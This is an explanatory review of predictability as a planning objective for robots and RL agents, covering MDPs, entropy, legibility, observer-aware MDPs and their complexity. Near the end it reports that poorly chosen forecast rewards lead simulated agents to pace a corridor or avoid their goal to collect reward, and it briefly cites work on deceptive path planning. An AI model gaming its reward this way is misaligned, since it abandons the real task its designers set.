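# Predictability as an Agent's Objective, and Its Conflict with Randomised Exploration

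## What it means for an agent to be predictable

An agent is predictable to the extent that an observer can forecast what it will do. For most machines, predictability is a by-product of how they work. A tram's path, for example, is easy to forecast because it runs on rails. Some researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, instead treat predictability as an objective. The agent chooses its behaviour partly so that an observer can guess it, and may give up some efficiency to do so. Other researchers have good reasons to reward agents for acting at random, and the two aims are hard to reconcile.

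A delivery robot is moving along a pavement towards a large planter, and a pedestrian is walking towards the planter from the far side. The robot can pass on the left or the right, and both routes to its destination are ten steps long. The pedestrian has to pick a side before the robot turns, and if they both pick the same side, one of them has to stop and back up. She knows where the robot is going and that it takes short routes, but she still can't predict which side it will pick.

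### The robot's choice as a Markov decision process

The usual model for a situation like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, here the robot's possible positions, and a set of actions, here moves in four directions. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) is a number assigned to that transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For a ten-step trip, γ can be 1, which leaves later rewards unchanged.

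A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of each action. It is deterministic if, in every state, one action has probability 1. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. The left and right routes then each have a return of −10, and choosing between them at random has an expected return of −10 too. Always going left is therefore an optimal policy, and so is tossing a coin at the planter. An engineer who cares only about reward has no reason to prefer either policy, but the pedestrian clearly does. Because the routes are exactly tied, the robot can be predictable without losing any reward. If the left route took twelve steps, always going left would reduce the robot's return by 2.

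Ties also occur outside this example. In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) count the shortest paths between opposite corners of an empty room on a grid. If the trip takes n moves across and m moves down, there are (n+m choose n) shortest paths, so five moves each way gives 252 equally good paths.

The pedestrian is the observer, the person or agent who watches and tries to forecast. Lepers and colleagues treat the observer as passive, meaning her guesses do not affect what happens to the robot. A real pedestrian also steps aside, so the planter example is a little more complex than their model.

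### Putting numbers on uncertainty

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the planter. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits (with natural logarithms the unit is the nat). Each side of the fair coin contributes 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 1 bit, and the pedestrian's best guess is right half the time. If the robot goes left with probability 0.9, the left side contributes 0.14 bits and the right side 0.33. That makes 0.47 bits, and a pedestrian who always guesses left is right 90% of the time. A robot that always goes left has entropy zero.

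Entropy and guessing accuracy often move together, but accuracy depends only on the probability of the most likely option. If the robot has six routes, one with probability 0.5 and five with probability 0.1 each, the best guess is still right half the time, as with the coin, but the entropy rises to 2.16 bits. Some methods in this field count wrong guesses and others measure entropy, so an agent can seem more predictable by one measure than by the other.

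A common way to get probabilities out of values is the softmax policy. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ > 0 is the temperature. At a high temperature all actions become about equally likely. At a low one the policy nearly always picks the best. With two routes, the odds depend only on the difference in value divided by τ, so at τ = 1 a 90/10 split corresponds to a value gap of about 2.2. With no gap the split is 50/50 at every temperature, however low. Cooling the policy removes the robot's mistakes, and it does nothing for the pedestrian at the planter.

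The same formula can also describe the observer's model of the agent, which need not match the agent's actual behaviour. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, by Fisac, Liu and colleagues, uses it this way. The observer expects a robot to be approximately optimal, so she gives every possible plan a probability that falls exponentially with its cost. A parameter β, which corresponds to 1/τ, sets how rational she takes the robot to be. The robot itself may follow a deterministic plan.

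### Where surprise comes from

The pedestrian may step the wrong way for any of three quite distinct reasons. She may not have known the robot's policy, the policy may have drawn an action at random, or the robot may have slipped on wet paving and ended up somewhere its action did not determine.

Suppose the company prints on the robot's lid that it breaks ties by tossing a fair coin. The pedestrian then knows the whole policy, but she will still guess wrong half the time, however long she watches the robot. Now suppose instead that the robot breaks ties by a fixed ranking of its four moves, which nobody outside the company knows. Its choice at every tie has zero entropy, but someone meeting the robot for the first time can predict that choice no better than a coin toss.

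Lepers and colleagues build both of these agents for comparison. One draws uniformly among the best actions, and the other chooses among them by a preset order. Four actions can be ordered in 24 ways. If a pedestrian starts out thinking all 24 orders equally likely and updates correctly on what she sees, her total surprise at the second agent's choices cannot exceed log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, however long the robot runs. The random agent adds a full bit of surprise at every two-way tie, so her total keeps growing as ties recur.

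There is an exact way to write this down. Let π be the agent's true probabilities at some decision and p the observer's forecast. The observer's expected surprise, in the sense of the average of −log₂ p for the action that occurs, splits into two parts:

−Σ π(a) log₂ p(a) = H(π) + D(π‖p)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy. D(π‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) log₂(π(a)/p(a)), which measures how far the forecast is from the truth and is zero only when they agree. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a study of how human-like language-model agents are in psychological tasks, uses this split, with a neural network model of human choices as the forecaster. For the robot at the planter it gives:

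| Robot's policy | Pedestrian's forecast | Entropy of policy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left 90% of the time | 50/50 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Left 90% of the time | Left 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Always left | Right 90% | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

A pedestrian who expects 50/50 is equally surprised, on average, by the coin-tosser and by the robot that always goes left. A sign on the lid describing the robot's behaviour would eliminate her surprise at the always-left robot but would not help with the coin-tosser. The worst case in the table is a deterministic robot paired with a pedestrian who is confident in a wrong prediction.

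A runner in Chicago met a cluster of Coco delivery robots clogging the sidewalk, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The company blamed an error that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Nothing in that account involves random choice, yet it is hard to see how a passer-by could have predicted the result.

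Time reduces this ignorance more for some observers than for others. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, argue that an agent of minimum entropy repeats one trajectory, so inference from past data forecasts it without error. This is right for an observer who has the past data and can find the pattern in them, but it may not hold for a pedestrian who has only just started encountering the agent. Some rules are also too hard for a person to use even after long exposure. For example, if a robot goes left whenever a scrambled version of its order number is even, a pedestrian can't forecast its turns perfectly, though anyone with the rule and a computer can.

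*PredictaBoard* (2025) builds this dependence into its definition of unpredictability, which is the smallest expected loss that any predictor can achieve within a given budget of resources. The paper is about predicting whether a language model's answer will be valid, but the definition also applies to predicting which way a robot will turn. Strictly speaking, an agent is therefore predictable only relative to an observer with particular knowledge and a particular amount of time to think.

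Noise in the environment adds a further complication, because an observer may be able to predict an agent's actions but not its positions. Lepers and colleagues put slippery cells into some of their grids, where a move has an even chance of carrying the agent two cells instead of one. If a robot always drives straight ahead on such a cell, its action entropy is zero, but its next position has one bit of entropy. The reverse can also happen. If a robot in a corner, with walls in front and to its left, tosses a coin to choose which wall to push against, its next action has one bit of entropy, but its next position is certain.

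A pedestrian who sees only a robot's positions sees the combined effect of its policy and its environment. The robot moves from s to s′ with probability Σ_a π(a|s) T(s, a, s′), and from that probability alone she cannot always tell whether the robot is slipping or choosing its actions at random. The robot cannot dry wet pavement, but it can partly control how much noise it meets by taking the dry side.

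### When predictability becomes strategic

Predictability is strategic when the agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on an observer's forecast. A tram is predictable without any strategy, and so is a robot that always goes left because "left" happens to come first in a list in its software. A rough test is whether the behaviour would change if the observer expected something else or were absent.

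Fisac and colleagues give a practical motive for predictability. They attribute serious failures in human-automation systems largely to "automation surprises", mismatches between what a machine is planning to do and what its operator believes it is planning. Their robots choose their early actions so that a collaborator can anticipate the later ones. At the planter, the robot might drift left well before it has to, perhaps taking an extra step, so that only one sensible continuation remains by the time the pedestrian must choose. Alternatively, it could do whatever she already expects.

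Either approach requires the agent to include a model of the observer in its planning problem. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP) for this purpose. Its reward depends on the state, the action and the observer's assumed belief about the agent. This belief comes from the agent's own model of the observer, which may be wrong. Miura and Zilberstein present the OAMDP as a simplification, arguing that the fully general problem requires a much more complex model that is hard to solve.

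Predictability is easily confused with legibility and explicability. Legibility is how easily an observer can infer the agent's goal from its behaviour so far. Explicability is how well the behaviour fits what the observer expects of an agent with some purpose. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difference between legibility and predictability with a household robot that picks up a knife. It acts legibly if its owner can tell that it is about to slice vegetables, and predictably if she can also tell in which order it will cut them. At the planter, the pedestrian knows the goal from the start, so she does not need to infer it. Both routes are explicable because either would seem reasonable to her, but she still cannot predict which one the agent will take.

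A plan can be predictable even when the observer is wrong about the agent's goal, as Chakraborti and colleagues note in *Explicability?* (2018), a taxonomy of such behaviours. If she thinks the parcel is for number 12 when it is for number 14, next door, she may still forecast the route past the planter just as well.

An agent can also model an observer, as the considerate robot does, in order to be harder to predict. *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* (2019) studies an agent that knows an outsider is trying to infer its future states from its past ones. The agent looks for the behaviour that makes its future states hardest to predict while keeping its expected reward above a set threshold.

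### The opposing pull

Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no incentive to be predictable, and that entropy regularisation, which rewards random action choice to encourage exploration, often makes the agent less predictable. In a game where an opponent could predict and exploit any fixed choice, a player can protect itself with a mixed strategy, which selects actions at random according to fixed probabilities.

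Researchers who want agents to be easy to forecast disagree about what to measure. Fisac et al. and Lepers et al. both model what a particular observer expects and have the agent plan around it, but they differ over whether the observer should judge whole courses of action or predict one step at a time. Jarne Ornia et al. instead reduce the entropy rate, the average entropy that each further step adds to the agent's sequence of states, which requires no model of an observer. In the planter example, lowering entropy removes the coin toss but may leave the pedestrian ignorant of the rule. Planning around her expectations helps only if the model of those expectations is right.

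The two arguments for randomness also have different grounds, so an answer to one may not answer the other. A learner randomises because of what it does not know about the world, whereas a player randomises because of what an opponent might know about the player.

Whether a learning agent can explore and stay predictable depends largely on whether exploration has to be random. A robot could try its less familiar route every tenth trip, and anyone who knew the schedule could predict it. If orderly exploration works well enough, predictability conflicts only with random exploration. Agents built on language models usually draw each word from a softmax distribution, and it is unclear how much of the randomness in wording carries over to the agent's actions. It is also unclear whether real observers, rather than the formulas used to model them, predict any of these agents better.

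## Planning for an observer who judges whole courses of action

A robot that picks its route with the pedestrian in mind needs a model of what she expects. The simplest model assumes that if she knows where the robot is going, she expects it to get there as efficiently as it can. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) built on this assumption to distinguish legibility from predictability, which roboticists had often treated as the same property.

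They start from two inferences an observer can make, one from action to goal and the other from goal to action. If she sees someone pour coffee beans into a grinder, she infers that the person wants coffee. If she already knows that the person wants coffee, she expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legibility depends on the first inference and predictability on the second, so motion is predictable if it matches what she expects given the goal. She compares the whole path the robot takes with the path she expected.

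### A reach in which predictability and legibility conflict

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. Let C(ξ) be the cost of a trajectory ξ, for instance its length. An observer who knows the goal expects the trajectory of lowest cost, and other trajectories become exponentially less predictable as their cost rises:

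predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

An observer who does not know the goal has to work it out from the part of the motion she has seen, from the start S to the current point Q. She considers how efficient that part would be as a way of reaching each candidate goal G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is the probability she gave G beforehand. The legibility of a motion is the average probability she gives the true goal as she watches, weighted towards the early moments.

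Suppose a robot hand has two bottles in front of it. Both stand 40 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the observer thinks them equally likely targets. The robot is reaching for the right-hand one. If every 5 cm of path costs 1, the formulas give:

| Path to the right-hand bottle | Length (cm) | Predictability relative to the straight path | Probability of the right-hand bottle once the hand is 10 cm forward |
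|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Diagonally right for the first 10 cm forward, then straight ahead | 44 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Two metres out to the right, then back | 393 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.98 |

She would expect the straight reach if she knew the target, but early on she can hardly tell which bottle it is for. Bending the reach to the right adds only 3 cm and lets her identify the target much sooner, but makes the reach about half as predictable.

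The third path is absurd, yet it gets the highest probability. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever bottle the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out of the observer's calculation and only the hand's current position matters. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with their own cost function, which penalises squared speed, legibility keeps rising however far the path bends. They therefore cap C, a constraint they call a trust region, so that the robot makes its motion as legible as it can without exceeding a set cost.

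### What viewers actually expected

To test the distinction, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a reach for one of two objects close together. The reacher was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot named HERB or a human with the head cropped out. Some viewers, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well the two matched from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

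The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The bent path scored higher on a measure combining speed and correctness, 6.75 against 5.73. Random guessing would score about 2.5 on that measure. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variance.

The predictability result also failed for HERB, the only real robot of the three. Viewers found its bent path at least as predictable as its direct one. The p-value printed for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant either, though it may be a misprint. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the other object as a prop. A robot that minimises the wrong cost is not predictable to anyone, and it seems that no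 single cost function would have been right for all five people.

A second experiment tested the trust region, with 297 usable responses to seven versions of the dot's path. Legibility rose as the cap on cost rose to 40, then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at a cap of 320, but most viewers of that version had stopped the video near the beginning, before the path became strange. So the researchers showed another 90 people the whole first half. Those who saw the 320 version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the 40 version, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

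### Choosing the start of a plan so that the rest is obvious

Neither property helps much at the planter, where the pedestrian already knows the goal and both routes cost the same. What she needs is for the robot's first few moves to settle the remaining ones. Fisac and colleagues call this t-predictability: the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the others. With the softmax observer from the previous section, it is

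P_t = exp(−β c(rest of the plan)) / Σ exp(−β c(alternative rest))

where c is cost, β is how rational she takes the robot to be, and the sum runs over every way of finishing the task from where the first t actions leave the robot. Setting t = 0 gives back predictability in the earlier sense.

Suppose the robot moves one cell to the left well before the planter, so that passing on the right would now take two more steps than passing on the left. With β = 1 per step, and counting one route on each side, the probability of "left" rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The robot searched over beginnings and endings together for a beginning that makes the ending easy to predict, rather than announcing a decision it had already made. Legibility involves no such search, because the goal is fixed in advance.

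The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because the number of possible endings grows very quickly. An ending's contribution to the sum shrinks exponentially as its cost rises, so Fisac and colleagues keep only a few of the lowest-cost endings. They tested this approximation on 270 random layouts in which a robot has to visit several targets in any order. It picked the same plan as the exact calculation in 242 layouts for t = 1 and in 263 for t = 2. Where the two differed, the approximation's plan still had on average 99% of the best achievable t-predictability.

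They then tested people's predictions online with 200 participants, not counting those who failed attention checks. Each participant watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Every participant saw three robots, one planning for each of t = 0, 1 and 2. Predictions were generally most accurate when t matched the number of targets the participant had seen, although after two targets, predictions were not significantly more accurate for the t = 2 robot than for the t = 1 robot. Across layouts and conditions, the model's predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at r = 0.87, which strongly supports the softmax observer in this task. But the researchers had deliberately picked layouts where the model predicted large gains, so it is hard to tell how often such planning would help in an ordinary layout.

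Fourteen people then worked with a real robot that shut down five power sources projected on the floor. Each participant used a phone to steer a toy robot, which had to reach the third, fourth and fifth sources before the other robot did. Participants completed more trials with the t = 1 robot than with one that took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

The online participants were less fond of the t = 2 robot, whose first two moves often looked senseless. One of those who had seen fewer than two targets wanted "to beat this robot against a wall". The moves can look senseless because the formula does not penalise the first t actions, however wasteful they are, as with the wild swing towards the bottle. Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted mix of several values of t would work best, but leave open how to choose the weights.

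### Plans that are expected and plans that are easy to guess

The same gap appears in the taxonomy in *Explicability?* by Chakraborti and colleagues, which treats a plan as predictable if its beginning leaves the observer few ways to complete it. An explicable plan can fail this test, as at the planter. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, if an odd opening move leaves only one sensible way to go on. This second case can arise only once the robot has moved. Before then, the observer has no opening to learn from, so the most predictable plan has to be one she already expects.

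*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) turns this into a score inversely proportional to the number of completions the observer can imagine. In the empty room from the previous section, with five moves across and five down, she starts with 252 shortest paths. If the robot makes its first five moves straight along one wall, only one of these paths remains. If it zigzags instead, making three moves across and two down, ten remain, although both routes are optimal so far. The score ignores how likely each completion is, so if the observer also considers slightly longer paths, they count as much as the shortest ones. The softmax version avoids this.

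People can often be assumed to expect short paths when an agent moves through space. Their expectations for tasks such as tidying a kitchen are much less clear, and some researchers have tried to learn them. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) assumes that people understand a plan by attaching a task label to each action. It scores predictability from pairs of labels, one for the current action and one for what comes next. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone can label an action without having expected it, which seems right. They also suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks, but will still need predictable behaviour, because even an observer with a perfect model of the agent may not know which of two equally good routes it will take.

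### Putting the observer's belief into the reward

In the models so far, each action has only one possible result in a given state. Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware MDP allows for uncertain results and is defined as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩. The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T and discount factor γ are those of an ordinary MDP, and ι is the initial state. Θ is a finite set of "types", or hypotheses about the agent, such as the goals it might have. B maps each history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the types, which is the belief the agent assumes the observer holds at that point. The reward R(s, a, b) depends on the state, the action and this belief b.

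B can be any function, but the usual choice is Bayes' rule with a softmax model of the agent. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the belief in type θ becomes

b′(θ) ∝ T(s, a, s′ | θ) · π(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Miura and Zilberstein give the example of a maze with two possible goals, A and B. The agent can stay put or move in any of eight directions, and it sometimes veers off course. At the start, a step south has probability 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. The transition probabilities are the same under both goals, so they cancel out, and an observer who began with even odds and saw the action would assign A a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05), or about 0.62. In their experiments on this maze, the observer sees only positions, so she must sum over the actions that could have led to each one, which should weaken the evidence somewhat.

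For legibility, R can be the negative of the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty in the true goal. If the goal is A, the step south raises this reward from −0.71 to −0.54, which is why the legible agent in the maze detours south.

For explicability, they add a third type, an agent that acts at random, and penalise the observer's belief in it. A random agent would pick each of the nine actions with probability 0.11, so it is more likely to step south than an agent pursuing either goal. If the observer starts with equal belief in A, B and randomness, the step leaves her belief in A at 0.33, lowers B to 0.21 and raises randomness to 0.46. The detour therefore makes the agent look more aimless, and in their maze an agent that cares about both legibility and explicability makes a smaller one.

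Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, use this extra type more broadly, to represent the possibility that none of the observer's ideas about the agent is right. Under this type, every behaviour is equally likely. They point out that earlier work on legibility gave this possibility a probability of zero, so a ridiculous route could count as legible as long as it was slightly more ridiculous under the other goals. If the starting probability is above zero, plans that make no sense to the observer also stop being legible. This fits the viewers who decided that the dot was heading for neither object, and it builds into the observer's reasoning the limit that the trust region imposes from outside.

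Predictability fits the OAMDP less well. Under the 2013 definition, the agent only has to maximise its ordinary reward. To express t-predictability, Θ would need a separate type for every possible trajectory, and crossing an empty room with ten moves along each axis already gives 184,756 shortest paths alone. When actions have uncertain results, the agent may be unable to carry out the trajectory the observer was meant to guess, which is one reason Lepers and colleagues turned to predictions of single steps.

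### What the simpler model leaves out, and why it is still hard

A fully general treatment would let the observer act and let each side reason about the other. The standard tool is the interactive partially observable MDP (I-POMDP), in which an agent holds beliefs about the world and about the other agent's way of thinking. Miura and Zilberstein prove that this reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

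1. The observer does nothing that affects the world.
2. The agent knows how she perceives and reasons.
3. She sees every state and every action.
4. The agent sees every state too.
5. The reward can be written in terms of her assumed belief.

Together these mean that the agent can calculate exactly what she believes after any history, so it never has to be uncertain about her.

The problem is still hard. With a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow exponentially. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the agent can't ignore how it reached a state, because that history shaped the observer's belief and the reward depends on that belief.

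The proof uses the observer's belief to record the values of variables in a logical formula. The agent sets some of the variables to true or false, chance sets the others, and setting a variable to false reduces the observer's belief in a matching type to zero. At the end, the agent earns a reward only if the recorded values make the formula true. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee the reward is then the same as solving a standard PSPACE-complete problem in logic. The planning problem is still NP-hard even if the agent must ignore history when it acts and its actions have deterministic results.

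An exact search could not solve some of Miura and Zilberstein's small test problems within an hour and two gigabytes of memory. UCT, which samples simulated futures, improved on the ordinary reward-maximising policy in every problem except one, where that policy was already optimal. However, UCT offers no guarantee after a fixed number of samples. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two methods that have guarantees, which they obtain by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid. The better one concentrates on promising states and performs about as well as the earlier approach when stopped early.

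In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use a standard planner instead of a special algorithm. They run it twice for each candidate goal, once freely and once with the observed actions forced into the plan, and divide the cost of the free plan by the cost of the forced one. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more likely the goal. Using ratios also helps in the reaching example. After a two-metre swing to the right, the ratios for the two bottles are 0.105 and 0.100, so the observer learns almost nothing from the swing. After the modest bend, they are 0.93 and 0.82. Persiani and Hellström still needed an extra term to keep legible plans from becoming too costly. They also stress that the robot has to evaluate its plan in the observer's model of the robot, which may differ from the robot's own.

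Papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the 2013 definitions and use learned models to generate the motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) both use diffusion models, which build a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot steer together. The robot has no goal of its own, so its movements instead show the goal it infers the person has, and the amount of control it takes shows its confidence in that inference.

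The third assumption, that the observer sees everything, has been the easiest to relax. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), Lepers, Thomas and Buffet let the observer see the agent only in certain cells, and the problem stays PSPACE-complete. In one maze with a single visible row, an agent heading for the left-hand goal steps into view at the far left, then disappears and comes back several times before going on to the goal. It does this because each appearance makes the modelled observer more certain, but a person watching might well conclude that the robot was broken.

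### Observers who move, and observers who suspect

The first assumption, that the observer does nothing, is doubtful whenever the observer is a pedestrian. Miura and Zilberstein give a crosswalk example in which a self-driving car brakes early to show that it has noticed someone. The simulated pedestrian takes a step forward with probability 0.9 at each moment, whatever the car does. They admit that this is not strictly realistic, but argue that it is reasonable for planning because the car is the one that has to adapt. However, the pedestrian's growing confidence that the car has noticed her then never affects where she walks, and affecting that is presumably the reason to give her confidence.

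Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 participants walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came towards them on every crossing. In a corridor, the efficient path to one end cannot be mistaken for a path to the other, so motion that signals the destination is both the most predictable and the most legible. By the definitions above, the robot that moved this way should have done well, but it did worst. People rated it 4.62 out of 9 for competence, against 5.75 and 5.66 for two robots that signalled a passing side and adapted it to the person, and they sped up and slowed down more around it. As at the planter, they already knew where the robot was going, and some complained that it took the same path they were taking.

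A fourth robot chose its passing side at random beforehand, signalled it and kept to it. People walked more smoothly around it than around a robot that did not signal at all, even though they rated the two equally competent. A random choice may therefore do little harm to how people walk if the robot reveals it early enough. However, participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where each robot was going did not differ significantly among the five robots, so the smoother walking is only indirect evidence of better prediction. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers to move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this benefit.

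Planners can include the pedestrian's response, but this makes the planning problem harder. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a paper on planning motion for several observers at once, describes a method by Geldenbott and Leung in which the robot and the pedestrian repeatedly adjust their planned paths to each other.

The observer may also realise that the robot is behaving in a certain way for her benefit. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that she does not expect the robot to model her, and they consider what happens if she does. She may then forgive a detour because she reads it as a message, and a small bend could convey as much information as a large one. But the robot now has to model what she thinks it is trying to tell her, and she may wonder about that in turn. The signal can also fail if she distrusts the robot. If it drifts left at the planter to reassure a pedestrian,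 it succeeds only if she believes it will keep going left. Miura and Zilberstein note that an observer who suspects manipulation may take an approach to one goal as evidence for the other, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies observers who learn from one encounter to the next.

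## Planning for an observer who predicts one step at a time

A robot can commit to a whole trajectory only if it is sure to be able to carry it out. It can't be sure on wet paving, where each move has an even chance of taking it two cells instead of one. After five moves it could be anywhere from five to ten cells along, so an observer who guesses every action correctly may still get most of the positions wrong. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2023) therefore gave the observer a smaller task in *Comment rendre des comportements plus prédictibles*. At each time step, she sees where the agent is and predicts either its next action or its next state. Then she sees what happened and predicts again.

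### Two ordinary planning problems

In the observer-aware MDP of the previous section, the observer is unsure about a type, such as the agent's goal, which stays the same throughout. Lepers and colleagues replace it with a quantity that changes at every step:

θₜ = φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The function φ selects the action aₜ or the next state sₜ₊₁, whichever the observer is predicting. The resulting model is called a predictable OAMDP, or pOAMDP.

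The observer knows the agent's task and expects it to follow a softmax policy for that task, written π_obs. When the agent is in state s, her forecasts are

b(a) = π_obs(a|s) for the next action

b(s′) = Σ_a π_obs(a|s) T(s, a, s′) for the next state

Neither forecast depends on how the agent reached s, because the observer already knows the task and can see the state. The agent's reward therefore depends only on the current transition, so its planning problem is an ordinary MDP.

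The agent therefore solves two MDPs. The first is the one the observer has in mind, and its solution gives π_obs and her forecasts. The second has the same states, actions and transitions, but rewards the agent for how accurate those forecasts are. Value iteration solves both by repeatedly recalculating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. This takes far less computation than solving the general OAMDP.

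Because of this simplification, a pOAMDP can't represent legibility or explicability, which both concern something fixed that the observer doesn't know. Its observer also never learns. If the robot has gone left at the last twenty ties, she still gives even odds at the next one, so a robot that breaks ties by a fixed ranking is as hard for her to predict at a tie as one that tosses a coin. People do notice such habits, as tests described later in the report show.

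### Four ways to reward a good forecast

It isn't obvious what the second MDP should reward. Lepers and colleagues compare four candidates, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose that in a corridor the observer gives the move forward probability 0.98 and the move back 0.02. In an empty room two moves are equally good, and she gives each of them 0.49. The four rewards are then:

| Reward | Formula | Forward in the corridor | Back in the corridor | Either good move in the room |
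|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | max b | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Probability | b(a) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Regret | b(a) − max b | 0 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Probability minus one | b(a) − 1 | −0.02 | −0.98 | −0.51 |

The confidence reward depends on where the agent is, not on what it does there. An agent in the corridor earns 0.98 whether it goes forward, as the observer expects, or turns back. It earns nothing once it has reached its goal, so it has a strong reason not to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking eight steps down the corridor to the goal earns a total of 7.6, whereas pacing the corridor forever earns 98. In the researchers' first maze, the agent avoided the goal, and in some cells it chose moves the observer did not expect in order to stay where she was confident.

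Rewarding the probability that the observer gave to the agent's actual move does not fix this. Turning back now earns only 0.02, but the agent still earns something at every step and nothing at the goal. If it paces forward and back, it earns 0.98 and 0.02 in turn, or about 50 in total, even though the observer is wrong about every second move. That is much more than the 7.6 earned by an agent that she predicts almost perfectly.

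Regret removes the incentive to collect rewards, because the agent's best possible score at any step is zero. But it removes too much when the observer is predicting actions. The most likely action under a softmax policy is always an optimal one, so an agent that avoids regret follows an optimal policy for the original task. Both moves in the room have zero regret, although the observer has little better than an even chance of guessing which one the agent will take. The 2013 definition of predictability gives the same result, which does not help the pedestrian at the planter.

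Minimising regret over states can do worse. In a dead end with walls on three sides, the observer might give the way out a probability of 0.4 and each of the three pushes against a wall 0.2. Moving out is the most likely action, but all three pushes keep the agent in the same cell, so that cell is the most likely next state, with probability 0.6. An agent that minimises regret over states therefore stays and pushes against a wall. Lepers and colleagues left open whether this reward always leads the agent to its goal without discounting. Their own dead end seems to show that it does not, because staying there has zero regret at every step, so the agent never has a reason to leave.

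The fourth reward is probability minus one, so the penalty at each step is 1 − b(a). If the observer draws her guess at random from her own forecast, this is the chance that she guesses wrong. Without discounting, the penalties over a trip add up to the expected number of wrong guesses. Each extra step in the corridor now brings a small penalty instead of a small reward, so the agent has a reason to finish. In the dead end, staying would bring a penalty of 0.4 at every step for ever, so the agent leaves. In a task that never ends, subtracting one from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the second and fourth rewards lead to the same behaviour.

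### How long a corridor is worth taking

Suppose the robot can leave a building by either of two doors, one eight steps away along the corridor and the other five steps away across the room. The expected number of wrong guesses is 8 × 0.02 = 0.16 along the corridor and 5 × 0.51 = 2.55 across the room, so the robot takes the corridor. The observer might not expect it to choose the longer route, and so might guess the first step wrong. Even then, the expected total for the corridor would be 1 + 7 × 0.02 = 1.14, less than half the total for the room.

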